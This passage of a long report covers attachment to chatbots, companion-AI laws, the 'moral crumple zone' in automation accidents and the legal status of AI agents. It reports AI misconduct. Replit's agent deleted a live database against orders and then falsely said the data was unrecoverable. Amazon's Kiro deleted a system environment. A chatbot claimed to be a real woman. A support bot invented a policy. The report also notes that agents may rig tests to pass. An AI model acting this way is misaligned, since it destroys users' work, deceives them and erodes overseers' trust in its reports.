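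This counts against Calo's claim that social effects last over time and don't depend on how familiar people are with the technology. If Heyselaar is right, chatbots might also lose their effect on people within a generation. But the old experiments may be a poor guide to chatbots. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, they typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot can remember a user and adapt to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but still expects people to respond socially to chatbots, partly because chatbots are still new and partly because they give much stronger social cues than desktop computers did.

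### Balkin on speech and substitution

In 2015, Balkin had already applied the argument to systems without bodies. He wrote that robots may seem alive because they move, but AI systems may seem alive because they speak, and that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. His example was the film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system.

Research on language models supports this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that Descartes considered the appropriate use of language the only reliable outward sign of thought. That rule worked until recently because only people could keep up a varied conversation. Now software can too, and people still perceive a mind behind the words, even if they know how the software works. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia",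 by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

Balkin also thought that "social valence" might be the wrong name. He argued that people let a machine stand in for a person or an animal in certain contexts and for certain purposes, and treat it as a thing the rest of the time. They do not usually mistake it for a living thing. He compared this substitution effect to a substitute teacher, who takes the class but may not get the students' full respect or the regular teacher's pension. He described a robot or AI agent as a "special-purpose" human being or animal. Its status is incomplete and unstable, and people change it when it suits them.

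Some substitution is emotional and almost instinctive, as when a soldier mourns a robot. Balkin observed that people would feel betrayed by a companion robot that sent their personal data to a company, but not by a camera and a microphone. Other substitution is deliberate. An employer may replace workers with machines that don't join unions or take coffee breaks, much as a cook uses margarine for the taste of butter without the calories.

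Balkin considered these to be two aspects of the same phenomenon, because in both cases people use the machine to meet a need and may come to depend on it. The machine can even be better than the person it replaces because it is only partly human. A robot carer, for example, doesn't get tired of its patient. People who deal with a machine are also dealing with whoever deployed it, whether or not they realize it.

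The children in the closet experiment fit this account very well. Most of them wanted Robovie as a friend and also thought it was fine to sell it. They seem to have judged Robovie on several scales, placing it close to a person on some and close to an object on others, rather than at a single point "halfway between person and object."

### Chatbots and their users

Surveys show a similar mixture of belief and disbelief about chatbots. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two thirds gave it at least some capacity, and people who used it more often tended to give it more. The two-thirds figure is generous because it includes everyone who chose a point above the bottom of the scale. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization,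 about one American adult in five said that some existing AI was sentient.

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 examined emotional use of ChatGPT. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small number of people accounted for a large share of them.

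The second, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones. Regardless of group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

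That last result is the one newspapers repeated, but it is the weakest evidence of cause. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. More relevant here, participants who typed showed more emotion in their messages, on average, than those who spoke, so a humanlike voice was not necessary for an emotional response.

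Rare responses can still involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is around 1.2 million people.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attachment seemed stronger than people's attachment to earlier technologies. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

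Some of the protesters objected because they had built their work around the old model or preferred its writing, not because they were grieving. But GPT-4o had been available for 15 months by then, so novelty can't explain much of the attachment. Heyselaar cites an experiment in which people's enthusiasm for a chatbot friend faded over three weeks. It may be typical for most users to lose interest while a minority become more attached.

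### What needed a body and what didn't

People clearly did not need an agent to have a body to become attached to it or to feel its loss. But the loss of GPT-4o differed from the kind Calo described. He asked what a court should award if someone destroyed a machine its owner loved. GPT-4o's users did not own the model, and the company that supplied it also took it away. Anyone who sued would have to overcome the terms of service before a court considered how to value an emotional bond.

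People also confide in text-based programs, and did so long before robot law scholarship. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In a 2018 experiment, Ho, Hancock and Miner had 98 people chat online with what they believed was either a person or a chatbot. Talking about their feelings helped them about equally in both cases.

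Calo worried that a robot with something like eyes, standing in the living room, would make people feel observed even if nobody was collecting anything. A chat window has no eyes, and Weizenbaum's secretary felt observed by Weizenbaum, not by the program. This may be one reason people confide in chatbots. Chatbot users have the opposite problem to the one Calo described, because they can feel unobserved even though the provider can keep a record. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

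People rarely attempt a physical rescue of a text-based agent, because it has no body to rescue. Users who wanted to save GPT-4o signed petitions. In the closest case, reported by Reuters in August 2025, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been failing since a stroke set out to visit a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. It had insisted it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. He apparently took the risk because he believed the chatbot was a person, whereas the soldier in Iraq knew he was running towards a robot.

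### Companion laws and the states' lawsuits

American legislatures began to respond in 2025. New York's law on "AI companions", which took effect on 5 November, covers systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by, for example, remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

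California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Operators must also publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images and, by default, remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

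The reminders would have been useful to the man in New Jersey, but they do little about the more common situation Balkin described. GPT-4o's admirers knew it was software, just as the secretary knew what ELIZA was. Reminding them every three hours is unlikely to change how they feel. The suicide protocols are better aimed because they apply to what the chatbot does when someone is in danger, whatever that person believes about it. Neither law limits a company's freedom to withdraw a companion, the kind of loss users protested most loudly.

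Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. The core allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), is that the company led people to believe ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would like to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

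In these suits, as in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, the plaintiffs blame a company for what its program's conversations did to people. The suits don't require a court to place ChatGPT anywhere between person and object. The states object to what OpenAI did and told the public, which fits Balkin's point that people who deal with a machine are dealing with its deployer. Calo was right that social responses to machines would end up in court, but so far the legal result has been more duties for companies.

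### An agent that edits files

All of this concerns chatbots that people talk to for company, advice or amusement. An agent that renames files or fixes code also writes fluently, but it spends most of its time on work the user may not watch.

Direct evidence about text-based agents is thin. An old experiment by Nass et al., which tested whether people would treat a desktop computer as a teammate, suggests that how people depend on a machine affects how they respond to it. Participants who expected to be evaluated together with the computer found it friendlier and more like themselves, and followed its suggestions more often. Merely giving the person and the computer the same team name had no such effect. More recently, *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) notes that people sometimes apologize to a computer for a mistake or ask its permission to speak,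 but carry only some of their social habits over to computers.

Carpenter's soldiers are probably the best comparison. They too were skilled people supervising a machine on consequential work, and they mostly saw it as a tool that kept failing them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, against his instructions. When he asked for an explanation, the agent produced a message that it had "panicked". Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but he also complained that it "ignores all orders", which people don't say of ordinary tools. A bomb-disposal robot that spun in circles annoyed its operator too, but it could not produce a written admission of fault.

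A working agent probably evokes a social response, but a narrower one than robots did. Freire and colleagues report that psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. A person could easily believe that a coding agent plans without believing that it minds being switched off. In Balkin's terms, the user has substituted it for an employee, not a friend. The likely risk is then misplaced trust. For example, a user might accept the agent's confident report that the files are safe because a colleague who wrote that way would have checked.

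The new laws assume that the two kinds of product can be told apart. New York's law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help. Both exclusions work for a program that only reconciles invoices, but they work less well for a general assistant, which may tidy someone's accounts and also discuss their divorce with them. California's law would probably still cover such an assistant because of the word "only", while in New York the company could argue that it had designed and marketed the product for work.

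## Does the blame fall on the person supervising an agent?

A user who accepts an agent's report that the files are safe may later have to explain why nobody checked. Elish described this position before such agents existed and called it a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

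### A reactor and an airliner

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

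The operators in the control room had little chance of working this out. No indicator showed them that the backup valves were closed. They could not read the level of the cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems but still claimed that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that other people had more control over the conditions behind them. Designers had built a control room that hid essential information. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and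 kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The pilots of an Airbus A330 steer through a computer, which normally overrides any command that would make the plane stall (lose lift). Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection turned off. One of the junior pilots then pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, and recovering from the stall required pushing the nose down.

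The plane's design made this mistake hard to notice. Each pilot had a separate control stick, and neither could feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose too high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

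French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the way the plane's systems gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had known that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring computers, and then had to take over suddenly at a very difficult moment. Research on automation had long shown that people's attention drifts and their skills fade when they only monitor.

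Elish also found that the rules help explain this pattern. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, and a federal regulation makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the flight. Under these rules, if the autopilot hands over in time and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned.

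On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal shifted the blame to Airbus and Air France, convicting them of corporate manslaughter and holding them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). According to the aviation magazine Airways, the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with the icing and the inadequate training. The president of the victims' association said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated".

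The convictions came 17 years after the crash and may not be final, since both companies said they would appeal again. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) notes that a lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that the alleged negligence caused the crash. Each company was fined €225,000, an amount it earns in a few minutes.

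### Why nobody blamed the Therac-25 technicians

Elish did not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not. The technician would then give another dose. A New York Times headline attributed the accidents to a "Computer Mistake", and patients sued the manufacturer.

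From the contrast, Elish drew three conditions under which a moral crumple zone is likely to form:

1. **People assign blame soon after a publicized accident.** The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer.
2. **The operator is present but lacks the information or authority to put things right.** At Three Mile Island the operators at least knew that something was wrong, so they could seem to have mishandled it. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of trouble except their patients' pain.
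3. **The system worked as designed.** The Therac-25 had a software fault. The airliner's computers did what Airbus had built them to do.

These conditions are plausible, but they are best read as hypotheses. They rest on three accidents that Elish chose herself, and "worked as designed" is too favorable a description of a reactor with a jammed valve.

She was also studying perceptions of blame, mainly in the American media, and said explicitly that she was not studying legal liability. She expected these perceptions to influence the law indirectly, through official accident reports and through people who never assert their rights because they believe the accident was their fault. Two car crashes show what happened when courts got involved.

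### The safety driver and the Autopilot verdict

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Elish opened her article with this crash before anyone knew whether prosecutors would charge Vasquez.

Federal investigators found a great deal wrong with Uber's system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber did not allow the software to brake hard in an emergency and left this to Vasquez. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which, Elish reports, would probably have stopped the car in time.

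Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car travelled about 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds before it hit Herzberg. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs roughly 60 metres to stop from that speed, so an attentive driver might well have saved Herzberg, if she was visible in the dark.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. But only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Tempe's police chief had suggested within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, and a county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal liability. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that Vasquez pleaded not guilty to negligent homicide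 in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The television station KTNV adds that, under the plea deal, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

This only partly fits Elish's idea, because Vasquez could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, had not supervised her properly and had disabled the automatic braking that might have made up for her inattention. Prosecutors charged only her, although investigators had traced the failure partly to Uber.

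A civil jury divided the blame differently in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

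On 1 August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the fault on Tesla, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), which was relaying a report by Electrek. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

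McGee had the information and the authority to stop the car, and Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. But Tesla had also encouraged people to think the driver hardly mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts that the court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That statement comes close to defining a moral crumple zone, and in this case it was evidence against the company.

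Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punishment has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak on its own, since a manufacturer can deserve punishment for its part in a crash even when the driver is mostly to blame. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court either to reverse the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

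### Experiments on blame

Some experiments support Elish's view that people are harder on the human. The most direct is by Awad and Levine (2020), who asked people to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, even if the machine was the main driver.

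People also blamed the machine less when a human was in the car. On average, they rated its blame and responsibility at 76 out of 100 when it drove alone, but at 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases.

The size of the difference in blame between human and machine is less certain. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine expected this difference to make juries lenient with carmakers. The *Benavides* jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it was not lenient with Tesla. Unlike the participants in these studies, jurors hear evidence about a car's design and marketing.

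With AI agents, people may instead blame the AI more than the user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does this by hacking bank accounts, which the user never suggested. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 points out of 100 for blame and the user 45. In a second study, one group read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, and that group gave the user 87 points and the AI 47.

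The two sets of results are compatible because the humans had different roles. Awad and Levine's standby driver was there to prevent the accident and failed, while Carro and Lagnado's user made an innocent request and hadn't been asked to supervise anything. A firm that adds an approval step may therefore lead the public to see its user as a supervisor who failed. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story mentioned the developer, people attributed less of the harm to the user but no less to the AI. Early news coverage that leaves the developer out could lead people to attribute more of the harm to the user.

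People in the supervising role may see it differently. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, but for some participants a support system greyed out all but four, two or one of them. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. They could also reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

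A person with a single button to press does not feel answerable, although everyone else may assume that they are. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human supervisor so that someone is answerable. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the result by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel responsible without giving them real control. The study measured how volunteers with a simulated drone judged themselves, so it can't show whether a court or an employer would have been as lenient.

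An older experiment suggests that the form of the machine matters too. Victoria Groom and colleagues (2009), in *I Am My Robot*, had 56 people assemble a robot, either humanoid or car-shaped, and then play a game with one. Participants saw the car as more of an extension of themselves than they did the humanoid. Calo (2010), in *Should The Law Punish Robot Tasks Differently?*, considered what this might mean for a soldier who misreads a situation and orders a robot to fire on civilians. If the soldier feels that the robot was partly to blame, punishment may seem unjust and may deter less. This was speculation, because Groom's experiment did not measure blame, but it is reasonable to ask the same question about agents that write to their users like a colleague.

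### Deleted data and an outage at Amazon

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The incident meets two of Elish's conditions, because it became public within days and Lemkin lacked the means to stop it. The platform did not enforce his instructions to the agent, and it kept his experimental work and live data together. Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

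Yet most of the blame did not fall on Lemkin. Some programmers said he had been foolish to trust the agent with live data, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He also announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Because Replit admitted that its product had not worked as it should, this case resembles the Therac-25 more than Three Mile Island.

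Amazon, by contrast, blamed "user error" and not AI for a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers there had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. It also described the interruption as very limited, affecting one service in one region.

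Amazon's explanation may be correct. Excessive permissions are a common cause of outages, and a careless engineer can delete an environment by hand. But the engineer didn't choose to delete this one, and excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent can make that choice. Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it didn't see the problem as one person's carelessness.

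The case fits Elish's idea fairly well. Amazon presented the technology as having worked as designed and the person as having failed. It isn't publicly known whether the engineer knew how much access the agent had and could have changed it. Calling the incident "user error" did little for Amazon's legal position, because the user was its own employee. It mainly protected the reputation of a product that Amazon sells to other companies, which is the kind of protection Elish had in mind.

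### Lawyers who did not check

Lawyers who file invented citations might look like another example. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a document citing six court decisions that did not exist. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had got the citations from ChatGPT and asked it whether the decisions were real. The other, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without checking it. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents listed several hundred worldwide.

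The chatbot in these cases worked as designed, in the sense that it produced likely text, but the lawyers had the information and authority to prevent the mistake. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists in a few minutes, and at ten minutes each, checking all six would have taken an hour. Courts have also long required lawyers to stand behind what they sign, whoever drafted it. Because the blame went to people who had control, this is ordinary professional negligence rather than a moral crumple zone.

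Blame is harder to assign when several people work on the same document. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another law firm, who used it to write a brief without knowing AI was involved. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not punish any individual lawyer. That seems a good way to avoid a crumple zone, because a firm can decide how much time people have for checking and a junior lawyer often can't. Checking 200 citations at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours, so if a partner gave a junior lawyer one evening to do it, blaming the junior for an invented citation would be close to what Elish described.

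### Forty-nine thousand lines a day

Programmers already use agents to produce far more code than one person can check. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original program had about 535,000 lines, so the agents translated nearly 49,000 lines a day.

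The best-known study of how fast people can review code, published by the software company Smart Bear in 2006, covered 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. It recommended reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because reviewers find fewer defects after that. Even at 500 lines an hour, one day's output from the Bun project would take 97 hours to review, and the whole program would take 1,070 hours, or about 134 eight-hour working days. An engineer reading at that speed for eight hours a day without a break would cover about 8% of the code produced each day. To cover all of it, they would have to read each line in 0.6 seconds.

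These figures are rough, because the new version may have a different number of lines from the old one and some of the code is probably repetitive. But no plausible adjustment would eliminate a twelvefold difference.

Programmers rely on automated tests instead. A test runs part of the program with a known input and compares the result with the right answer, and a computer can repeat thousands of tests after every change. This method suits a translation particularly well because the old program already provides the right answers. The new language, Rust, also helps because its compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs.

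Tests, though, catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for, so a program can pass them all and still contain a security hole. An agent may also make a test pass by changing the test or by writing code that handles only the tested cases. And tests don't stop an agent from deleting a live database while it works.

An engineer in this position can still decide which tests the code must pass, what the agent may access, whether there are backups and when the result is good enough to release. It would be fair to blame them for releasing the program without adequate tests if they had the time and authority to insist on better testing, but not for missing one bad line among the 49,000 that arrived that day, even if a company policy stated that a human had reviewed the code.

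Approval buttons raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Elish mentions Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. Many coding agents similarly ask permission before running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading them. If the one dangerous command looks like the previous fifty, the person who approved it had little chance of noticing it, even though they had the authority to refuse it.

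People can also take the blame without having agreed to supervise anything. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published records of accidents involving its self-driving cars and blamed human drivers for all but one. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions. She suggested that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case those drivers were taking all the blame for a shared failure.

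### When firms blame the machine

Firms sometimes do the reverse and blame the software. The best-known example is Air Canada, which tried to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the software logged them out when they changed computers. A support agent called "Sam" told them by email that this was a new policy, but Sam was a program and no such policy existed. After some customers cancelled their subscriptions, a co-founder apologized and attributed the false answer to a "front-line AI support bot". That was true, but it didn't explain why the company had let an unlabelled bot answer customers alone.

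A machine can appear to accept the blame, as Replit's agent did when it wrote that it had "panicked". In January 2026 several news outlets reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had apologized for generating sexualized images of minors, but it wrote the apology because a user asked for one. Such apologies can draw attention away from the people who decided how to build the program and what safeguards to give it.

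Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, use Elish's term for this reversed pattern, in which accountability slides onto the agent. They trace it to psychological vocabulary. In 2023, for example, Microsoft said that long conversations could leave its Bing chatbot "confused", as if the problem were the chatbot's state of mind rather than how Microsoft's product handled long inputs. They acknowledge that they can't show different wording would have changed Microsoft's engineering decisions. Extending the term this way also loses part of its meaning, because Elish was concerned about injustice to a person, and blaming Grok probably wrongs no one except the people harmed by xAI's own decisions.

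A company's choice of excuse seems to depend partly on what it sells. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user, while Air Canada, whose business is flights, blamed its chatbot. Balkin expected this opportunism. Under California's AB 316, a firm can no longer blame its agent in court but can still argue that someone else was at fault, so it has more reason to blame the person who approved the agent's action.

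## Are AI agents treated as tools, as persons or as something between?

A company that blames its own software for a mistake is treating the software as somebody who can be at fault. In law, an entity that can hold its own rights and duties is called a legal person, and it can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies and cities are legal persons although they aren't human, so it isn't absurd to ask whether a program could be one. Long before AI agents went on sale, lawyers had given four answers: a program is a tool, a legal agent, something between a thing and a person, or a person.

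### A tool, whatever it looks like

Neil Richards and William Smart, the lawyer and the roboticist who opened the first We Robot conference, thought that robots were tools and would remain so for many years. Their paper, *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, starts from the point that lawyers deal with anything new by comparing it with something old. A bad comparison can do harm for decades. In 1928 the US Supreme Court treated wiretapping as a matter of trespass and found that federal agents who tapped a bootlegger's phone lines had not searched anything, because they had not entered his house. The Court did not overrule that decision until 1967.

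Richards and Smart worried most about comparisons between robots and people. They used the term "android fallacy" for the assumption that a robot is like a person because it looks or behaves like one. Engineers encourage this assumption when they call cameras "eyes" or describe a robot as scared of an obstacle.

Their best argument is that appearances are a poor guide to who is in control. An autonomous robot and a remote-controlled one can look identical. The children who pitied Robovie, for example, were watching a robot controlled by a person. A lawyer who asks what the robot "decided" may forget to ask who built it and who deployed it. This mistake is easier to make with AI agents because they write in the first person.

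But "tool" is also a comparison, so by Richards and Smart's reasoning we should check whether it fits. Someone using a hammer chooses every blow, while someone who asks an agent to reorder toner chooses almost none of the steps. Calling the agent a tool means that the agent itself is not responsible, but leaves open which of the people involved is.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Commercial lawyers faced this gap in the 1990s, when companies began to let their computers order goods from each other. A contract normally requires two parties to agree, and it was not obvious that anyone had agreed to an order no person had seen.

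The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, removed the doubt. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions. A person can also contract with a program, such as by pressing a button they know will complete a sale. The statute calls a program that initiates or answers transactions without human review an "electronic agent".

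The drafters explained in their official comments that an electronic agent, despite its name, is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Courts had reasoned this way before. In 1972 a federal appeals court held State Farm to an insurance policy that its computer had reinstated, reasoning that a computer's errors are those of the people who program it.

The rule makes good practical sense because a shop that receives an order cannot see the buyer's software or know its instructions. The buyer chose the software, benefits from it and can limit it, so it is cheaper for the buyer to prevent mistakes than for shops to investigate every order.

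In 1999, thirteen years before the first We Robot conference, the drafters assumed that the programs of the time could act only within preset instructions. But they thought that later programs might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

### An agent that isn't a person

Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, thought it was too crude to treat such programs as tools. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), they proposed treating some programs as legal agents, like an employee who buys supplies for a company.

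An employee binds the company only when acting within the authority the company has given them (actual authority) or has led outsiders to believe it has given them (apparent authority). Otherwise, the company can refuse a contract the employee signs. Under the tool rule, a user is in principle bound by whatever the program does. Chopra and White thought that distinguishing authorized from unauthorized acts would divide the risk more fairly between users and the people their programs deal with.

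They also argued that none of this requires a program to be a legal person. The common law has long let people appoint agents, such as children, who could not make binding contracts for themselves. American law did not follow them here. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

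Calo complained that Chopra and White gave no test for when to pretend that software has intentions. This complaint is weaker for contracts than for crimes. Suppose an AI purchasing agent reads an email warning that a batch of cartridges is faulty, and buys the batch anyway. Existing agency law usually treats a company as knowing what its agent learned on the job. The pretence has a clear purpose here, because otherwise companies could avoid inconvenient knowledge by having software read their mail. In a criminal case, the same pretence could help a deployer argue that the program formed the guilty intention by itself.

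### Something between

Calo expected the law to need a third category because robots blur the line between people and instruments, and he argued that courts with only two categories would keep misclassifying machines. One of his examples is an autonomous submarine. International law allows "vessels" to pass through another country's waters, but a submarine that nobody sufficiently controls may not count as a vessel. The United States might then lose its right to send one past China.

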